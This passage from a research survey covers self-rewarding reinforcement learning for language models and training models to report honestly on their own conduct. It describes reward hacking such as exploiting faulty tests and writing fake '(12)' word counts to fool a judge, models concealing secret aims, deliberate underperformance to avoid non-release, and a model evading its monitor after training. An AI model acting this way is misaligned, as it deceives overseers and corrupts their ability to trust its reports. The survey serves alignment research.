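Their method, Intuitor, has the model write seven answers to each question and calculates the self-certainty of each. GRPO rescales these scores within the group, and the update makes the more confident answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with several rewards and measured its accuracy in percent:

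| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Right answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Confidence did slightly worse than the other rewards in mathematics but better in programming, which was not part of the training.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K. Before this training, it mostly wrote repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format. The reward contained no answers, so the model must have learned the arithmetic in its earlier training, and here it largely learned to use that knowledge in a chat. The same method failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of a Llama 3.2 model that had no training in chat.

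### How self-reward collapses

A model can earn the highest possible self-reward without giving right answers. If it answers "12" to every question, it always agrees with itself and gets the full majority-vote reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems. The model's accuracy on other tests initially rose as fast as it did when training on right answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on right answers eventually reached. Then the self-reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

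He and colleagues compared five self-rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found the same rise and fall. The form of the failure depended on the reward:

- One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, so the model learned to write very short answers.
- Two rewards used average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat predictable text.
- Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

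Changing the training settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps.

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for low uncertainty. Its main answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured.

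Over 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon agrees with itself on every question. All the answers in a group then get the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the model. On a large set, new questions keep arriving, and giving every question the same answer becomes an easy way to raise the reward. This would explain why *TTRL* worked well on tests with few questions. Stable training does not make the answers right, and *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the results depend heavily on which questions the model receives.

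How long a model can train this way before it collapses depends on what it already knows. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also finds that a model's prior reasoning ability determines whether this training succeeds. He and colleagues found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on right answers. They propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test for choosing which model to train. They call this test label-free, but they define collapse by how often the self-reward matches the true one, and measuring that requires right answers.

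### Gains from random and wrong rewards

An improvement after training does not prove that the self-estimate was informative. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

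Random rewards should cancel out on average, for the same reason that the button's bonus did in decoupled approval. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for why they did not:

- GRPO *clips* its updates, meaning it limits how much each one can change the model. This may treat likely and unlikely answers differently and so strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that such updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.
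- The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.
- Strong models may improve under almost any reward. Other experiments found gains outside the Qwen family and too small an effect from clipping to explain them.

These experiments used different models and settings, so the question remains open. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to study what a model already knows. Early in a model's initial training, neither random nor correct rewards helped much. Correct rewards began to help later, and at some stages a few runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

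Wrong rewards can also help. He et al. picked 32 problems on which a model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model with those answers as labels. Its accuracy on two other tests still rose. The labels could not have taught it correct solutions to the 32 problems, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps to commit to an answer or to write it in the expected format.

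The results of Zuo and colleagues contain a similar hint. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 32.5 percent of the second-hardest, and it wrote its longest responses to the easiest ones. It probably failed many of the easiest problems for reasons other than difficulty. Training raised its accuracy on them to 71.2 percent and cut the length of its responses by almost three-quarters.

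Researchers need to repeat the training with random rewards to find out how much the self-estimate contributes. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, and random rewards made it much worse, so the effect of random rewards doesn't explain its gains under self-certainty. Zuo and colleagues mainly compared their models with untrained ones. Their 36.7-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is weak evidence for voting, because random rewards also improved that model on that test. The 15.1-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing, since random rewards did little for Llama models.

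### What the repairs add

One fix is to keep the reward from changing as the model trains. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every question once and used the saved results as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. A model that answers "12" to everything now gets a reward only on questions where the saved label is 12. But the labels contain no new evidence, so training doesn't correct the wrong ones.

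Freezing the model that judges confidence had the opposite effect. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to score self-certainty, the model in training learned to exploit the score after about 100 steps. It added a second, already solved problem to each answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable in the same test when the judge was updated along with the model. A frozen judge leaves more room for cheating than a saved label because it scores any text, including text unlike anything it handled well before, while a label is only compared with the final answer. Updating the judge doesn't guarantee stability, though, as the longer experiments of He and colleagues show.

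Choosing easier questions can also delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO questions on which the starting model's answers agreed most. Over three passes through these questions, the model reached about the same accuracy as one trained on correct answers to the whole set. This selection uses no outside information. It works if the model tends to be right when its answers agree, but it would also keep any question that the model consistently gets wrong.

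Early stopping does use outside evidence, but very little. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its peak at that point. The known answers can only affect which saved version of the model the developer keeps. Choosing one of 16 versions, for example, provides no more information than four yes-or-no answers. That can prevent a collapse, but it can't correct the model's mistakes on particular questions. Yuan and colleagues also relied on outside judgement, using another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions.

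Training on some right answers as well adds much more evidence, but the result depends on how developers combine them with the self-estimate. Zhao and colleagues first gave confidence and right answers equal weight in every update. The model scored 63.2 percent on MATH-500, slightly below the 63.6 percent it reached with right answers alone. When they trained it on confidence for one pass through the data and on right answers for a second, it scored 67.2 percent, compared with 64.4 percent after two passes with right answers. This is possibly because the first pass made the model's reasoning more coherent, so there were better attempts to reward in the second.

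A model can check its own work when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model wrote solutions to arithmetic puzzles like those in *Countdown-Code*, where it has to reach a target number, and then judged whether each solution was correct. Its judgements became less accurate after about 200 steps, as it learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own check, but they then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

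This check uses only the puzzle and the model, so it adds no outside evidence. It still works because the puzzle contains everything needed to tell whether a solution is right, and the model can do the arithmetic. A calculator would be safer because training the model cannot change how the calculator adds.

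## Models that report on their own conduct and aims

Most tasks can't be checked as reliably as a calculator can check a sum. A language model that passes a programming test by exploiting a fault in the test earns the same reward as it would for a correct program. The model may still have information about what it did, so developers can ask it for a *self-report*, a statement about its own conduct or aims. Self-grading replaced the outside reward with the model's own judgement, whereas self-reporting keeps the task reward and adds a second source of information. Somebody else has to judge the model's report, unlike in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, where the models had to judge an outside reporter.

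### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train such reports, which the company calls *confessions*:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A message from the developer asks the model to report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and aims that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It explains whether the answer met each one and notes anything it was unsure about.
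4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores only the report. It looks at whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties included.

The judge's score never changes the reward for the answer. If the model cheated and admits it, it earns a high reward for the report and keeps the reward it got by cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

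OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts, broken instructions and *scheming* (secretly pursuing another aim). On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases.

This percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unreported is higher. The model left 22 percent of its violations unreported if it broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, and about 7 percent if it broke them in 60 percent of cases.

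Barak and colleagues later compared the model's reports from before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to say it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training the model rarely claimed to have misbehaved.

An inaccurate report can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

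| Cause | What could help |
|---|---|
| The model does not know what it did, or why | better self-knowledge |
| The model knows but misreports | a reward for honesty, or practice in admitting mistakes |
| The judge cannot tell a true report from a false one | outside evidence, or questions with checkable answers |

### When admitting a violation pays

Suppose a model has broken an instruction. The judge credits a truthful admission with probability $a = 0.95$ and catches a false denial with probability $d = 0.3$. An admission also costs the model $k$ in task reward. Admitting is then worth $a - k$ on average and denying is worth $1 - d$, so admitting pays if

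$$k < a + d - 1.$$

If an admission doesn't reduce the task reward, it is worth 0.95 and a denial is worth 0.70. If it reduces the task reward by 0.5, it is worth only 0.45, and training pushes the model towards denial. With the judge in this example, an admission is worth at least as much as a denial only if the reduction, $k$, is at most 0.25. For an admission to be worth more when $k$ is 0.5, the judge would have to catch more than 55 percent of false denials. Keeping the two rewards separate sets $k$ to zero, so even a poor judge may be good enough.

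Barak and colleagues explain why a model might cheat on a task but not on the report. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution passes the tests 10 percent of the time, while a trick passes them 50 percent of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also fool the judge of its report half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward for the report as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. The judge is likely to do so, because the model only has to point to the trick and the judge only has to check it.

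OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule. An equally weak judge graded the model's reports, but they became more accurate, and eventually the model reported nearly all its failures. This supports the argument in cases where a violation is easy to check once somebody points it out.

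The argument is weaker for violations that are hard to explain. If the judge accepts 60 percent of truthful admissions and catches 5 percent of false denials, denying earns an average reward of 0.95 and admitting earns 0.60, even with separate rewards. OpenAI expects honesty to earn more reward because a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one, but it describes its experiments as small and as a proof of concept.

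A weak judge also discourages reports of doubtful cases. Suppose the judge credits a truthful claim of compliance with probability 0.95 and a false admission with probability 0.1. If the model puts the chance that it broke the instruction at $q$, then on average

$$\text{admitting is worth } 0.95q + 0.1(1-q), \qquad \text{denying is worth } 0.7q + 0.95(1-q).$$

Admitting a violation earns more reward on average than denying it only if $q$ is above 77 percent. If the judge caught 90 percent of false denials, the threshold would be 50 percent. The high threshold may be one reason that almost all the unreported violations OpenAI examined came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed, and few looked like attempts to mislead.

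These calculations apply only during training. Afterwards no judge scores the reports, so developers depend on the model to keep reporting as it learned to. A model that could detect that training had ended might stop doing so. The model also gets little practice in reporting kinds of misconduct that rarely occur during training.

### Practice in admitting mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to be honest about what it had done, without using a judge. They generated 385 factual questions at high-school level and wrote two short conversations for each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained the model on these 770 conversations, none of which involved a hidden aim.

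They then gave the model long tasks, with instructions to pursue a secret aim and not reveal it. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing a particular airline that cost far more. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a secret aim. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained version nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have a secret aim in at most 1 percent of the runs without one. The F1 score, which is high only if a model admits most real aims and rarely invents one, rose from 0 to 0.98.

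Li and colleagues also asked the models what their aim was. They divided each aim into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model's answers revealed 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, while the original model's answers revealed none. When the instructions also included an innocent cover story, the trained model's answers revealed as much as before in three of the four tasks.

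Variations on the training data suggest why this works. When the model was trained only on the admissions, and not on the wrong answers that came before them, it revealed no details of its aims. Li and colleagues also tried very hard questions to which the model always gave a wrong answer, usually the same one. Training it to call those answers false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. The training therefore seems to strengthen the connection between what a model believes and what it reports. It does not correct the beliefs, so a model that wrongly thinks it did well will honestly report that it did.

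Some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less obedient. Its instructions were to keep the aim secret, so it could admit the aim only by breaking them. After the training, it followed the developer's instruction over a conflicting one from the user 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. The training improved the model's reports, but the model still carried out its secret aims as successfully as before.

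*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. Switching it off restores the original model, which avoids side effects on ordinary work. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own misconduct as it happened in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*. This reduced the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 misbehaved successfully without being detected from 56 to 6 percent.

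### Habits acquired in training

Li and colleagues tested models that could read the secret aim in their instructions. A habit acquired through training is harder for a model to report, because no text in its input describes the habit.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to report such habits. They trained about 600 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own habit. They tested it on 56 other models that had worrying habits and had been further trained to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses for each model, so these figures overstate how often it could identify the habit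 with a single guess.

A further test addressed reward corruption directly, using a model that another team had trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model and to hide this. Over 100 questions, the model admitted 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. But it never said that it was trying to get a high score from the reward model, which was the purpose of all these behaviours.

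The adapter also produced false reports. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately performed below their ability. About 33 percent of these models' responses described this behaviour, but so did 16 percent of responses from models with other behaviours. One such response therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming. The method did improve with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 38 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77 percent for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size.

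*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trains a new adapter for each model it examines, using that model's own data, so it does not need hundreds of example models. Asking a model questions without this training seems to be a poor substitute. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about aims and training to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version with a known hidden objective, and found both models' answers unreliable. The paper warns that this also affects lie detectors, because researchers cannot label an answer as a lie if the model may not know the truth about itself.

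### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge, because most AI assistants behave alike. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separate accuracy from self-knowledge. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, cheating for reward and lying under pressure. In the flattery test, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many school and university subjects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour.

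| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after reading the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after reading the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after reading the test questions | 0.35 |
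| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Some evaluations could not have shown self-knowledge, because the models behaved too similarly in them. But the models differed greatly in tests that required following a company's policies while using tools, and their self-reports were almost as weak there. The most capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not do detectably better than smaller ones.

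Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they estimated their own rates at an average of 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not cheat is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it only with the kinds of prediction it had practised. The training also changed that behaviour, so the model's answers partly described how it had behaved before. A developer who trains a model to predict itself has to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

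### Questions with checkable answers

A model's report on one finished answer may be more accurate than its prediction about its behavior in many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the internal activity behind a single response may contain the information needed for such a report, but that it does not record how often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of cases.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to use this information. It gives Qwen3.6-27B an *observer*, a role separate from the user and the assistant, which answers questions about the assistant. The observer and the assistant run on the same weights. In one exercise, researchers instruct the assistant to talk like a pirate, for example, and the observer has to explain the style without seeing the instruction. In another, the observer predicts what the assistant will do,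 and the researchers check the prediction by running the assistant several times. Developers can verify the observer's answers to these questions, whereas OpenAI's judge has to decide whether a report is convincing.

The researchers then tested the observer on misconduct that its training had not covered, such as agreeing with users to please them, giving false answers under pressure and falsely claiming to have run code. The scores below give the probability that a method rates a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random case without misconduct, so guessing scores 0.5.

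| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Translating its internal activity into words with a separate decoder | 0.796 |
| Having an outside model read the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Giving the assistant the observer's training | 0.877 |
| Asking the separate observer | 0.907 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper takes this as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights and internal activity. But both models did worse than the outside model in the table, which had no such training, so something other than lack of this access may have lowered their scores.

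The observer's lead also depends on how it answers. When it reasoned in writing and then stated a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as a much larger outside model. The experiment covered one model, and the test for cheating on code had only 40 cases. The experiment also does not show whether the observer can report internal states that do not appear in the assistant's behaviour. The paper cites work by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in which models could report concepts that researchers had inserted into their internal activity, but this is a narrower ability than explaining their own actions.

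Models seem to report their reasons less reliably than their actions. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have prevented its release. After confession training, it often admitted the wrong answers without explaining why it had given them. Barak and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect when a hint or bias had influenced an answer. A monitor that read the model's confession often did worse than one that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before answering.

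### What a report adds about the true reward

An accurate admission shows that the observed reward was too high. If a program received the full reward of 1 for passing its tests and the model admits that it exploited them, developers can rule out every reward function that gives the program that reward. They still do not know the program's true reward, or which program would have been better.

A denial is also evidence if developers know how often the reports are wrong. Suppose 10 percent of passing programs cheat, and the model reports cheating for 80 percent of those programs and for 1 percent of the rest. The chance that a program cheated is then 90 percent if the model reports cheating and about 2 percent if it denies it. To estimate these error rates, developers need some cases where they know from another source what happened.

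Even a perfectly honest report depends on what the model thinks its designers wanted. If the agent in the boat race could describe its conduct but believed the aim was a high score, it would report full compliance, and a judge with the same belief would agree. More honesty training would not correct this shared mistake. Similarly, Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer every question honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

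Developers who receive an admission may want to deduct the unearned reward. But the model then loses $k$ by admitting, which can make denial more rewarding. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar in their programming experiments, where they penalised the model using a detector that worked from its report on its own code. Late in training, only 1.6 percent of the passing solutions involved cheating, so the model had not just learned to hide it. But honest solutions also became rarer, because in some runs the model stopped writing solutions at all, probably because the detector's penalty on honest code exceeded the reward for passing. The decline did not appear with a detector fitted to more complete labels, so it may have been caused by the detector's errors rather than the use of self-reports.

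*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Developers can instead use the reports to, for example, find and repair a faulty test or remove cheats from a set of training examples. Until they do, a model with separate rewards continues to earn reward for cheating, even if it reports the cheating honestly. OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, to use alongside other safeguards. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers its 2026 flagship model, describes a safeguard that does not rely on the model to report itself. A separate system monitors all external use of the model with tools, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour.
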